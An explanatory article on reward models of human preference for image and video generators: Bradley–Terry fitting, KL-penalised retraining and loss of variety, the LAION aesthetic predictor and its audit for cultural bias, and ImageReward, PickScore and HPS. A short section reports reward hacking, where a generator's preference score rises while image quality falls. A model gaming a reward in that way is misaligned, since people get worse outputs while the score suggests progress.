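# Reward models of human preference for steering image and video generators

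## How human ratings become a signal that steers a generator

A reward model for image and video generation is a neural network that predicts how much people will like a generated picture or clip. Its developers show people many outputs, record their ratings or choices, and fit the network to those records until it can score outputs that nobody has rated. Developers then use the scores in place of people's opinions to choose training images, to pick among outputs, and to retrain the generator, the model that makes images or video from a written prompt. The approach came to images from language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

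In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), Ban, Hsu and colleagues fitted a reward model to about 5 million votes from Arena, a site where visitors compare two images made for the same prompt without knowing which model made which. They combined its score with automated checks of whether each image matched its prompt, and used the result to retrain the image generator FLUX.2-dev. The generator's rating on Arena's public leaderboard rose from about 1133 to 1202, with a margin of error of 13 or 14 points on each figure. On the usual Elo scale, that 69-point lead means the retrained model would win roughly 60% of direct votes against the original.

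### From noise to an image

Many current image and video generators are diffusion or flow models, which start from random noise and turn it into a picture in many small steps. (Others, such as those in *Balancing Performance and Diversity in GRPO Autoregressive Text-to-Image Post-Training* (2026), predict an image piece by piece, much as a language model predicts words.)

The flow version is the easier one to follow. During training, the developers take an image from their collection and a field of random noise of the same size, and mix the two in some proportion t between 0 and 1:

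mixture = (1 − t) × noise + t × image

The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the image's caption, and predicts the difference between the image and the noise. Researchers call this difference the velocity because it gives the direction and speed of travel from one to the other. Training reduces the squared error between the predicted and true differences over many images and values of t.

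To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise at t = 0 and updates it repeatedly. *Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* (2026) describes this as a loop of K equal steps. In each step, the network computes the velocity, and the software adds 1/K of it to the current state and moves t forward by 1/K. For example, if a pixel starts at −0.4 and will be 0.8 in the finished image, its velocity is 1.2. With four steps, the pixel gains 0.3 each time, passing through −0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 before reaching 0.8.

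Real runs are less tidy because many training images could lie behind the same noisy mixture. *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) points out that the best prediction under squared error is the average of all the velocities compatible with that mixture. At the start, this average is a vague blend. Fewer candidate images remain after each step, so the broad layout tends to settle before the fine detail.

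The older diffusion formulation adds noise to an image in many small steps and trains the network to predict the noise, which the generator then removes step by step. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that diffusion and flow are mathematically equivalent descriptions of one process. In either version, different starting noise gives a different picture. A generator is therefore best thought of as a probability distribution that makes some images likely and others very unlikely for a given prompt.

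### Why imitation does not produce what people like best

This training aims to make new samples follow the same distribution as the training data, flaws included. If one in twenty dog photographs in the collection is really good, then about one in twenty dog pictures from a generator that matches the distribution perfectly will be really good. The squared error has no term for whether anybody likes the picture, so a dull product shot and a prize-winning portrait each count as one more example to reproduce.

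*Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (Ma, Wei et al., 2026) describes a performance ceiling set by a fixed dataset and a loss that only rewards reconstruction. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) adds that people use generators for purposes the training objective never measured, and that even very good models often miss what users asked for or would have preferred. More data of the same kind does not help, since it only makes the model imitate that data more exactly. Training also needs information about what people like.

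### Ratings and comparisons

Human preferences can be collected by showing someone an image and asking for a score from 1 to 10, which software can immediately average or compare with a threshold. But raters use the scale differently. One may give a 7 to an image that another gives a 5, and the same rater may be more generous on another occasion. Two good images also often both get an 8, even though most people would choose the same one if they saw them together.

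In a comparison, the rater sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks one instead of scoring each on a scale. The record of that choice is a preference pair. A single choice doesn't show how large the difference between the outputs was, but it can capture differences too small to change a score.

*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods by having the same professional annotators use both. The annotators marked each video from 1 to 5 and also judged pairs of videos, on visual quality, motion and fit to the prompt. The researchers then trained one reward model on the marks and another on the paired judgements, using increasing shares of the data. Both models improved with more data, but the one trained on pairs stayed ahead throughout. The researchers' explanation is that annotators could still tell two videos apart after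 giving them identical marks. The test set also consisted of paired judgements, which probably favoured the model trained on pairs somewhat, but predicting which of two outputs people will prefer is close to what a reward model has to do.

### The Bradley–Terry rule

A pile of choices is not yet a score. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every output has a hidden score r, and that the difference between two scores fixes the probability that a person prefers one output to the other:

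P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If image a scores 1.2 and image b scores 0.2, the difference is 1 and the probability is 0.73. A difference of 3 gives 0.95.

To fit a reward model, the developers run both images of each pair through the network and compute a loss that is small when the model gave the actual winner a high probability:

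loss = −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser))

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose a, and 1.31 if the rater chose b. Training then adjusts the network to raise the winner's score relative to the loser's, and the strength of the adjustment equals the probability the model had given to the opposite result. The strength is 0.27 when a wins, as the model expected, and 0.73 when b wins. The adjustments cancel out when 73 raters in 100 choose a, so the fitted score gap settles at the value that reproduces the real split. Lai and colleagues state formally that minimising the loss brings the model's predicted win rates as close as possible to those in the data.

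The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. Because the two images in a pair share a prompt, the votes also do not determine how scores for different prompts compare. If an image of a castle scores 1.2 and an image of a cat scores 0.9, these votes do not show that people like the castle better.

The rule also reduces a whole population's preferences to one score per image. If half the voters love a watercolour and dislike a photograph, and the other half feel the reverse, the two images get equal scores, just as they would if nobody had a preference. Some teams collect more than a choice between two options. In the video comparison, annotators could also declare a tie, and the model was fitted with an extended rule that gives ties a separate probability, because the plain rule often gave large score gaps to pairs that people had judged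 equal. Even so, it is hard to tell from the scores whether people were indifferent or evenly split.

### Raising the score without leaving the original model behind

With a reward model in hand, the simplest plan would be to retrain the generator for the highest average score. Developers generally add a brake. They keep a copy of the generator as it was before preference training, the reference model, and charge a cost for moving away from it:

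objective = average reward − β × KL(new generator ‖ reference model)

The KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average, over the new generator's outputs, of the logarithm of each output's probability under the new generator divided by its probability under the original. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

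This problem has an exact solution. For a given prompt, the best possible generator produces each image x with probability

new probability of x = reference probability of x × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof takes a few lines. Write p for the new generator's probability and q for the reference's. The objective is the average of r − β log(p/q), and that is the same thing as the average of −β log(p / (q × exp(r/β))). Up to a constant, this is −β times the KL divergence between the new generator and the distribution in the formula. A KL divergence cannot fall below zero, so the objective is highest when the two coincide.

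If the reference model produces two images equally often and their rewards differ by 1, the odds in favour of the higher-reward image become exp(1/β) to 1. At β = 1 the odds are 2.7 to 1, so that image appears 73% of the time. At β = 0.1 they are about 22,000 to 1, and it appears over 99.99% of the time.

The 73% matches the figure in the Bradley–Terry example because, with β = 1 and equal starting chances, the generator makes the two images in the same proportion as voters chose them. Lowering β to 0.1 raises those odds to the tenth power, so the 27 people in 100 who preferred the other image would see it about once in 22,000 attempts. This can happen even if the raters are honest and the reward model is perfectly accurate.

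Lowering β also reduces variety when there are more candidates. Suppose a prompt has ten equally likely compositions, with scores in a narrow range from 0 to 0.9, in steps of 0.1. At β = 1, the highest-scoring composition makes up 15% of the outputs, up slightly from its original 10%. Its share rises to 63% at β = 0.1 and to nearly 100% at β = 0.01.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) work through this algebra in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* and conclude that the objective itself causes the loss of variety. With a β of 0.001, which they describe as common, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one output more than 10^43 times as likely as another. Their experiments use language and chemistry models, but the same formula applies to images. Without the penalty, training ends with a single output, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) had already observed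 for language models in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Values of β from different papers are not directly comparable, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

*Beyond the Dirac Delta*, by Liu and colleagues, shows that two versions of Stable Diffusion produced repetitive pictures, with similar subjects and layouts, after being retrained to raise a preference model's score. Liu and colleagues also found that real training can lose more variety than the formula requires, partly because the penalty acts only on images the generator still makes. Once a style stops appearing in the training batches, no signal remains to bring it back.

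Because the formula multiplies the reference probability, an image that the reference model could never make stays impossible, however high its reward. A rare image can become common, though. If it starts with a 1% chance, against 99% for a rival that scores 1 point lower, its chance rises to 2.7% at β = 1 and to 99.6% at β = 0.1. The description of reinforcement learning by Ma and colleagues as a way to find solutions outside the original distribution therefore needs some care under this objective.

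### Where a score can act

Preference data can enter at several stages in the life of a generator.

- Data filtering removes low-scoring images before the generator is trained at all, as with the aesthetic score from LAION, a group that publishes open image datasets.
- Best-of-N selection makes N outputs for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.
- Reward guidance pushes each generation step slightly in the direction that raises the score, and leaves the generator itself unchanged.
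- Reinforcement learning, in methods such as DDPO and Flow-GRPO, has the generator make batches of images and then adjusts it so that the high-scoring ones become more likely.
- Gradient fine-tuning, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes for both images and video, works backwards through the reward model to calculate how each change to the generator would alter the score.
- Direct training on comparisons, as in Diffusion-DPO, fits the generator to the preference pairs themselves and needs no separate reward model.

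Best-of-N is the simplest of these methods and a useful baseline for the rest. It needs no access to the generator's internals, but it takes N times the computation for every picture delivered and can only pick from what the generator already makes. If 5% of outputs for a prompt are good, a batch of 16 contains at least one good output 56% of the time. If 0.1% are good, the figure is 1.6%, and a more accurate scorer can't raise it. Retraining takes its extra computation once and shifts the odds for every later picture.

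Several of these methods are more closely related than they appear. The video researchers derive both reward guidance and a form of direct training on comparisons from the KL-penalised objective. In their version of guidance, a strength setting corresponds to 1/β, so a user who raises it gives up variety for a higher score, as lowering β would, but can choose the setting for each clip.

### Reward hacking

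Reward hacking happens when the reward model's score rises but people see no improvement. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) defines it more strictly as optimising an imperfect stand-in for the real goal in a way that worsens results on that goal. Ban and colleagues saw this stricter form when they trained FLUX.2-dev on a preference score alone. The score kept rising while image quality levelled off and then fell.

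Reward hacking requires errors in the reward model's scores, whereas variety shrinks even when every score is right. A low β encourages both. A reward model is most likely to be wrong about images unlike those its raters saw, so Lai and colleagues recommend collecting comparisons on outputs close to those of the generator that developers intend to train. The KL penalty also helps, by keeping the generator's images similar to those it made before.

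## The LAION aesthetic score: one number used to filter training images

The best-known scorer for filtering training images is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor from 2022. LAION is a non-profit that Christoph Schuhmann, a German high school teacher, founded in 2021. Its largest dataset, LAION-5B, lists 5.86 billion web images with the text that website owners attached to them. In *Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Thorp count about 140 million images from the shop platform Shopify and 72 million from SlidePlayer, a site for sharing PowerPoint files. They calculate that looking at every image for one second would take 781 years of full-time work, so software has to pick out the good-looking ones.

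### From picture to number

The predictor starts with CLIP, an OpenAI network that maps images and texts into a shared space where matching ones lie close together. CLIP turns an image into a list of 768 numbers, called its embedding, and a much smaller network turns the embedding into a rating from roughly 1 to 10. LAION trained only the smaller network on human ratings and left CLIP unchanged. The predictor doesn't use the caption, so an image gets the same score whether or not it matches its caption.

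The small network has five layers, which makes it sound cleverer than it is. Neural networks normally apply a nonlinear function between layers, for example one that sets negative values to zero. Schuhmann left these functions out, and without them a stack of layers does the same work as a single weighted sum:

score = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₇₆₈e₇₆₈ + b

The e's are the numbers in the embedding, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) reports that some nonlinear versions predicted the ratings slightly better, but LAION chose the linear version because its ranking of LAION-5B images looked best to the team.

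A weighted sum applies the same weights to every image. If blur lowers the score of a passport photo by half a point, it also lowers the score of a picture of a racing cyclist by half a point, unless CLIP already represents the two kinds of blur differently.

### Three sets of ratings

The ratings came from three datasets. *AVA* (Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin, 2012) collected about 255,000 photographs from DPChallenge, a website where photographers enter themed contests and vote on the entries. The second dataset, *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions*, came from a bot on the chat platform Discord that generated images from volunteers' prompts and asked them for ratings. Biderman's paper on it reports over 238,000 generated images and 176,000 ratings of aesthetic value. LAION added the third, LAION-Logos, to improve the scoring of images that contain text.

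*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of all three. The table uses its counts, which for Simulacra include only rated images. Its count for LAION-Logos is well above Schuhmann's figure of 15,000.

| | AVA | Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | LAION-Logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 255,530 photographs | 146,372 generated images | 26,730 images from LAION-5B |
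| Raters | DPChallenge members | 294 AI enthusiasts | 18 volunteers |
| Average ratings per image | 210 | 1.2 | 1.48 |
| What they judged | An entry in a themed contest | The image by itself | The image by itself |

About 312 people supplied the ratings for 40% of the training images. The 50 most active Simulacra raters gave 87.4% of that dataset's ratings, and its documentation warns of a taste for fantasy and the "nerdy". DPChallenge had far more raters, but Buschek and Thorp found that among its 50 most active reviewers, 95% of those who gave a location lived in the United States, Canada or Europe. Caldas Vianna had already objected, in *Visual Artificial Intelligence's Matter of Taste*, that such systems pass on the taste of people with computers, internet access and an interest in synthetic images.

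The way the datasets were combined gives more weight to the smaller groups of raters. Schuhmann included each dataset once in the training data, so an image with one rating counts as much as an image with 210. Based on the averages in the table, one Simulacra vote had about 175 times the influence of one DPChallenge vote. Random variation in raters' moods mostly cancels out over 146,000 images, but a preference shared by the 50 most active raters would not.

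### Contest votes and lost disagreement

Schuhmann describes the predictor's output as the score people would give, from 1 to 10, if asked how much they like an image. DPChallenge voters instead scored entries in a contest with a title, such as "Skyscape", and a short description, and the site ranked the entries within each contest by average score. A 6 for a skyscape may therefore not be comparable to a 6 for a picture in a contest on the theme of fear.

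Murray and colleagues concluded that gloomy themes lower a contest's scores. Contest averages clustered around the middle of the scale, but "Despair" averaged 4.79, "Fear" 4.80 and "Pain" 4.82. Weaker entries could also explain some of the gap. A model trained only on the pictures and their average scores cannot separate the two effects, so it can learn to rate pictures lower because they are frightening. Scores also tracked skill, since two of the five highest-scoring contests were open only to previous winners.

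Averaging also hides disagreement, as the Bradley–Terry rule does. If everyone gives one photograph a 7, its average is 7. If half the voters give another a 9 and half give it a 3, its average is 6. A cut-off at 6.5 keeps the first and drops the second, although half the voters liked the second more than anybody liked the first. Murray and colleagues found that, among pictures with similar averages, those with widely spread votes tended to have unusual styles or subjects. One entry in a contest called "Faceless" averaged 5.46 with a very wide spread, and the comments suggested that many voters found it funny while others may have found it rude. They published the full distribution of votes for every image so that researchers could study such cases, but the predictor uses only the mean.

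The wording of LAION's question looks like a smaller problem. Offerman (2023), in *Aesthetics in Visual Training Datasets*, compared it with other ways of asking, including a question about aesthetic value, a ranking task and a choice between two images. LAION's question did as well as the alternatives, except for ranking, which did worse. The samples were small and all the pictures showed buildings.

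### From score to training set

LAION fitted its first predictor to a few thousand Simulacra ratings alone, and its second to all three sets of ratings. In the score counts LAION published for the first version, about 15% of the English-captioned images scored 6 or higher. With the second version, only about 0.5% did, so a score of 6 is hard to interpret without knowing which version produced it.

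Schuhmann used the second version to sort 2.37 billion images with English captions into overlapping subsets:

- 4.5 or higher: 1.2 billion images, about half of the total
- 5 or higher: 600 million, about a quarter
- 6 or higher: 12 million, one in 200
- 6.5 or higher: 625,000, about one in 3,800

Moving the cut-off from 4.5 to 5 removes half of the remaining images, while moving it from 5 to 6 removes 98%.

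The early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights anyone could download, used the lower cut-offs. According to Rombach and Esser's model card *Stable Diffusion*, version 1 first trained for 431,000 steps without an aesthetic filter. The later stages used images that scored above 5 and made up 740,000 of the 1,171,000 steps leading to version 1.4. The filter also required a minimum image size and a low estimated chance of a watermark, so comparing early and late checkpoints doesn't isolate the effect of the aesthetic score. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* also lists an aesthetic filter, and *coreml-stable-diffusion-2-1-base*, a version of the card for Apple's software, gives the cut-off as 4.5.

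Researchers then found other uses for the score. Taylor and colleagues note that many teams fine-tune generators on the 6.5 subset, and that one study measured a generator's quality as the percentage of its outputs scoring above 6.5. IQA-PyTorch packages the predictor as a ready-made quality metric (*Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch*). DDPO and Flow-GRPO used the score as a target for reinforcement learning, while the company Krea refused to select images by such scores. Using the score both to filter training images and to evaluate generators is circular, because a generator trained on high-scoring images will tend to produce more of them. Its higher test score is therefore not independent evidence that people like the results.

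### What scores above 6.5

Taylor and colleagues audited the second predictor in 2026. They compared the captions of LAION images scoring above and below 6.5, then ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York and on 81,444 works from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly Western art from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s.

For the captions they used pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of a simple ratio:

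PMI = log (share of captions above 6.5 with the term / share of all captions with the term)

Zero means that a term is as common above the cut-off as in the whole collection. "All captions" here means those of the 1.2 billion images that had already scored 4.5 or more. Words for women had the highest value of any identity terms and appeared in the captions of 15,706 images scoring above 6.5. Terms for men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews and Muslims were below zero, while terms for Hindus, Buddhists and Christians were above it. Some of the counts are very small, with "gay" appearing in 102 captions above the cut-off, "lesbian" in 20 and "non-binary" in none.

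These words are weak evidence of what the pictures show. The captions are alternative text from web pages, which is meant to describe an image for people who can't see it. Buschek and Thorp found that site owners often write it for search engines, and many of the examples they give read like product names. Taylor and colleagues point out that captions seldom mention whiteness, because writers treat it as the default, so the low result for terms such as "Caucasian" may be a poor measure of who is in the pictures. The search term "white" also matches white dresses and white walls.

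The 6.5 subset also draws more heavily on sites where photographers and artists show or sell their work, such as 500px and DeviantArt. A portrait photographer may title a picture "Woman in red", while a news site would give the person's name. The predictor may well favour pictures of women, but showing this would require labelling the people in a sample of images and comparing scores within each type of site.

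The museum test uses the Met's own records to describe the works, not captions. Only 177 of the 249,351 images reached 6.5. They included 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. The printmakers Katsushika Hokusai and Utagawa Hiroshige made 55 of them. No image from the departments of Islamic art, Egyptian art or the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania reached that score. Taylor and colleagues call this an "imperial gaze", a judgement of all art by white Western taste.

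The 177 museum images that passed the cutoff were one in 1,400, while the rate in LAION's English collection was one in 3,800. Museum images therefore passed between two and three times as often as web images.

The differences between departments are large, as this selection from the audit's results shows. The percentages follow from its counts.

| Met department | Images | Median score | Share at 6 or more | Number at 6.5 or more |
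|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 21% | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 8.2% | 15 |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 0.7% | 13 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 4.1% | 60 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 0.03% | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0% | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0.1% | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0.02% | 0 |

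Culture alone doesn't explain this table very well. European sculpture and decorative arts have almost the same median as the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, and Greek and Roman art, which is central to the Western canon, comes last. The low-scoring departments all have many photographs of objects such as vases, masks and statues. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for flat, figurative pictures may explain part of the pattern, and they cite the European sculpture result themselves. They attribute the high scores of the Japanese prints to a long Western fascination with "eastern" art, which is less convincing because it could account for high scores in almost any non-Western art.

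The predictor may still be culturally biased. European paintings score far above everything else, and a fair test would compare them with Persian, Indian and Chinese paintings. The Met's records include the medium of each work, so someone could run this test.

The audit's cut-off of 6.5 is also higher than those used for Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, which affects what the audit implies about generators. At Stable Diffusion 2's cut-off of 4.5, most images would have passed in 17 of the Met's 19 departments, including the department of African, ancient American and Oceanic art. At Stable Diffusion 1's cut-off of 5, most would have passed in only four departments: European paintings, photographs, drawings and prints, and a private collection that the museum keeps together. The bias that Taylor and colleagues found would therefore have affected the first version's training data much more than the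 second's. However, they measured the predictor and did not trace the effect into either generator's pictures.

### Street scenes and abstract paintings

WikiArt allows a cleaner comparison in one respect, because nearly all of its works are Western and most are two-dimensional. The predictor's scores for these works depend strongly on subject and style. The median score is 5.97 for cityscapes, 5.90 for portraits and 5.87 for landscapes. These three genres make up 39% of the collection but 73% of the works that score 6.5 or more. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings scored 6 or higher.

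The contrast is sharper between individual artists. Works by the French street-scene painter Edouard Cortès have a median score of 7.09, and 208 of 214 score 6.5 or more. So do 168 of 170 works by Antoine Blanchard, who painted similar subjects. Only one of Pablo Picasso's 762 works reaches 6.5, and none by Andy Warhol or Salvador Dalí do.

Paintings by Cortès and Blanchard make up roughly one in six of the WikiArt images scoring above 6.5. If WikiArt files all their paintings as cityscapes, removing them would erase that genre's lead by cutting its share of images at 6.5 or more from 11.7% to 3.9%, about the same as for landscapes. The broader contrast between figurative and abstract work doesn't depend on these two painters.

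Taylor and colleagues suggest that photorealism might be a better description of what the score measures. That fits the scores of the abstract paintings, but not those of Hokusai or the Impressionists, whose median of 5.89 is slightly above that of the Realists. High scores seem more closely tied to a recognisable scene, street or face. In a random sample from all three collections, all 27 images that scored 6.5 or more showed a nature scene, a city or a person.

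They also read the caption results as a sign of a "male gaze", an art-historical term for pictures of women composed to please a male viewer. The scores of the nudes in WikiArt do not support this reading. Only 3 of 1,923 reached 6.5, and their median of 5.45 is well below that of portraits. Style may partly explain the low scores, as many modern nudes are far from realistic.

To find out where the preferences came from, Taylor and colleagues reconstructed the predictor's development from public traces: the code, the datasets, LAION's announcement and a ten-minute video they found through an old Discord message. In the video, Schuhmann explains that he chose the linear design "just from visual inspection" and weighted the datasets according to his own taste. He also says he has lost some of the code and asks for volunteers to improve the predictor, which was used to filter the training data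 of a major generator. AVA's photographs make up 60% of the predictor's training images, which plausibly explains its preference for photographic scenes.

Schuhmann settled the predictor's design by eye, but the ratings came from hundreds of volunteers and more than 50 million DPChallenge votes. Taylor and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they write that the predictor follows the taste of one man.

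### The argument from agreement between networks

A defender of aesthetic scores could reply that the raters' narrow background matters less than it seems, because beautiful pictures share a structure that any good vision network will find. *Representing Beauty* (Rusnak, 2025) makes an argument of this kind, based on a measure of how similarly two networks arrange the same pictures. The measure counts how many of each picture's nearest neighbours are the same in both networks' embedding spaces.

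Rusnak compared DINOv2, a network trained on images without captions, with four others, including a version of CLIP trained almost entirely on Chinese data. On photographs from AVA, DINOv2's overlap with the others was higher for well-rated images than for badly rated or middling ones. By a statistical measure, the well-rated images were further than the badly rated ones from ImageNet, a standard collection of web photographs. This counts against the explanation that the networks had been trained on more pictures like the well-rated ones. The gap remained after Rusnak added a set of mainly Asian artworks scored by Chinese raters and kept only one image per subject, in case the well-rated images covered fewer subjects, which by itself raises the overlap.

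This counts against the view that beauty in these networks is only Western habit, but it is much harder to conclude from it that beauty is objective. Overlap in neighbours shows that two networks sort pictures alike, and involves no preference for any of them. A well-lit photograph with one clear subject is probably easier to sort than a cluttered snapshot, and people probably also rate it higher, so clarity alone might produce the result. The control for subject is also rough, because it relies on a classifier trained to name objects in photographs, which Rusnak applied to artworks as well.

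Even if the argument succeeded, it would not justify LAION's score. Rusnak and Taylor et al. could both be right, because networks could share a real structure for well-liked images while a weighted sum fitted to ratings from hobby photographers and AI enthusiasts still scored street scenes too high and abstract paintings too low.

In *Understanding Machine Taste*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) had 28 configurations of vision-language models, which are language models that also take images or video, choose between pairs of K-pop music videos with the sound off. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. For the 14 girl groups in the study, it ranged from 0.47 to 0.77. Six audio models that compared songs agreed much less, from 0.14 to 0.43, though they came from only two model families. The visual agreement is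 substantial, but overlapping training data could produce it just as easily as a shared perception of quality. Wang and colleagues warn that the rankings may reflect biases in the training data and are not an objective standard.

Comparisons with people are more relevant, but there are few of them. Wang and colleagues found that the models' combined ranking rose with early YouTube views for all three groups they checked, but only one of the correlations remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Views also depend on fame and marketing. Offerman compared the LAION predictor itself with people's ratings of building pictures and found a partial match. Where the raters came from made no detectable difference, which mildly favours the idea of shared taste. The mismatches were most noticeable among images people rated very high or very low, and a strict cut-off such as 6.5 depends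 on accurate scores at the top of the scale.

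## ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv3: models that predict which image people prefer

The LAION predictor ignores the prompt, so a generator trained on its score could ignore the prompt too without lowering that score. In the spring of 2023, several research groups built scorers that take both the prompt and the image as input, and fitted them to people's choices between images made for the same prompt. All the groups used the Bradley–Terry rule or a formula that reduces to it. The models differ mainly in who made the choices and what instructions those people had.

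### ImageReward

For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) started with DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts typed into Stable Diffusion and the resulting images. They chose 10,000 varied prompts with four to nine images each and hired raters through a data annotation company. The raters scored each image from 1 to 7 for overall quality, fit to the prompt and fidelity, meaning whether things are depicted correctly (a unicorn should have one horn, for example). They also ticked boxes for faults, and flagged about 21% of the images for body problems such as deformed limbs. They then sorted the images for each prompt into five slots from best to worst, with at most two in a slot. The work took two months and produced 136,892 comparisons for 8,878 prompts.

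The raters also had rules for hard cases. In most tasks, they had to rank a realistic and harmless image above one that matched the prompt better. The comparisons therefore reflect the researchers' rules as well as the raters' own preferences.

ImageReward builds on BLIP, which, like CLIP, was trained on images and captions. CLIP processes image and text separately and compares them only at the end, while BLIP uses the image features as it processes the text. A small network then turns BLIP's output into a score. ImageReward picked the image that raters preferred in 65.1% of 6,399 comparisons for new prompts, against 50% for guessing. A version built on CLIP reached 63.0%.

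People did hardly better. On a separate set of 778 pairs, two raters made the same choice 65.3% of the time, and two of the researchers did so 71.2% of the time. ImageReward matched a single rater in 65.3% of cases. (The same table puts agreement between one rater and the raters' majority at only 53.9%. That is hard to explain, because a person should normally match a majority at least as often as another individual.)

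### Pick-a-Pic and PickScore

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected choices between images from the people who wrote the prompts, whereas paid raters judge images made from other people's prompts. The researchers built a free website and advertised it on Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. A visitor typed a prompt, received two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The site then replaced the losing image with a new one and repeated the comparison until the visitor changed the prompt.

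The version used for the paper has 583,747 training comparisons from 4,375 users and 37,523 prompts. A later release has 851,293 pairs for 58,960 prompts, according to *FestDPO* (2026). Because the winning image stays on screen, one good early image can win many comparisons in a row. Prompts that occur more than 50 times make up only 4.7% of the distinct prompts but 34.9% of the comparisons. To compensate, Kirstain and colleagues gave each comparison less weight the more often its prompt appeared.

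They trained PickScore, a version of CLIP, on these choices in under an hour on eight graphics processors. The network gives the prompt and the image an embedding each, of the same length, and the score is

score = T × (prompt embedding · image embedding)

The dot means multiplying the two embeddings number by number and adding up the products. T is a constant from CLIP's own training.

This example compares two images, using invented embeddings of three numbers each and T set to 100. The prompt "a dog on a beach at sunset" has the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0). Image a shows a large dog under a dull sky, and its embedding is (0.2, 0.15, 0.97). Image b shows a tiny dog under a glowing sky, and its embedding is (0.1, 0.2, 0.97).

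score of a = 100 × (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.15 + 0 × 0.97) = 24

score of b = 100 × (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.97) = 22

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(24 − 22) = 0.88

If the prompt changes to "sunset over the sea", with the embedding (0.28, 0.96, 0), the same images a and b score 20 and 22. Image b becomes the predicted favourite, with a probability of 0.88.

During training, a tie pulls the predicted probability towards 0.5. For testing, Kirstain and colleagues also let PickScore predict a tie when the two probabilities were close enough. A correct prediction earned one point, and a prediction earned half a point if either it or the human label, but not both, was a tie. PickScore got 70.5% on this measure, while the LAION predictor got 56.8%, the same as random guessing. A scorer that called every pair a tie would also get 56.8% if about 14% of the pairs were ties, and the LAION predictor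 may have done just that.

Human experts scored 68.0%, so Kirstain and colleagues called PickScore superhuman. The experts were the researchers' friends and colleagues, and they had to guess what a stranger had wanted from a short prompt. Kirstain and colleagues acknowledge this and say it shows the value of asking the people who wrote the prompts. A better comparison would be how often those people make the same choice when they see a pair of images again.

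PickScore was also useful for best-of-N selection. Raters preferred the image it selected to the generator's ordinary output in 71.4% of comparisons, and to the LAION predictor's selection in 85.1%.

### The first two Human Preference Scores

The Human Preference Score (HPS) is a series of three models from overlapping teams in Hong Kong and mainland China. *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first version, using about 25,000 choices from a Discord channel where people requested several images at a time and picked one.

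For the second version, *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired 57 people, including seven who checked the others' work. Fifty of the 57 were under about 35, and none had special training in art. They ranked images made by different generators for the same prompt, sometimes along with a real photograph. The dataset, HPDv2, is usually credited with 798,090 comparisons. Most of them come from 107,515 groups of four images, each ranked by one person. Ranking four images yields six comparisons, so the number of separate judgements is much smaller than 798,090.

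Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the DiffusionDB prompts as plain sentences. About 15% of the originals named the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5% contained "artstation", a site for professional digital art. Removing such words made the prompts clearer and fairer to generators that had never learned them, but also removed much of what the original users had asked for.

The instructions required raters to rank a more attractive and realistic image above a blurry or distorted one, even if the poorer image fitted the prompt better, and to use the prompt only to decide between images of similar appeal. This helps to explain why the LAION predictor, which ignores the prompt, reached 76.8% on the HPDv2 test, compared with 74.0% for ImageReward and 65.1% for CLIP without any preference training. The test also includes pairs from generators of very different quality. Raters agreed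 on 93.1% of comparisons between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the much weaker GLIDE, but on only 65.2% of those between two versions of Stable Diffusion.

HPSv2, a version of CLIP trained on this data, reached 83.3%. Two individual raters agreed with each other 78.1% of the time.

### How agreement between people limits accuracy

A scorer can agree with people more often than two people agree with each other, without judging better than either of them. Suppose 80% of people prefer image a to image b. Two people picked at random agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A scorer that always chooses a agrees with a random person 80% of the time, which is the highest possible rate because the other 20% prefer b.

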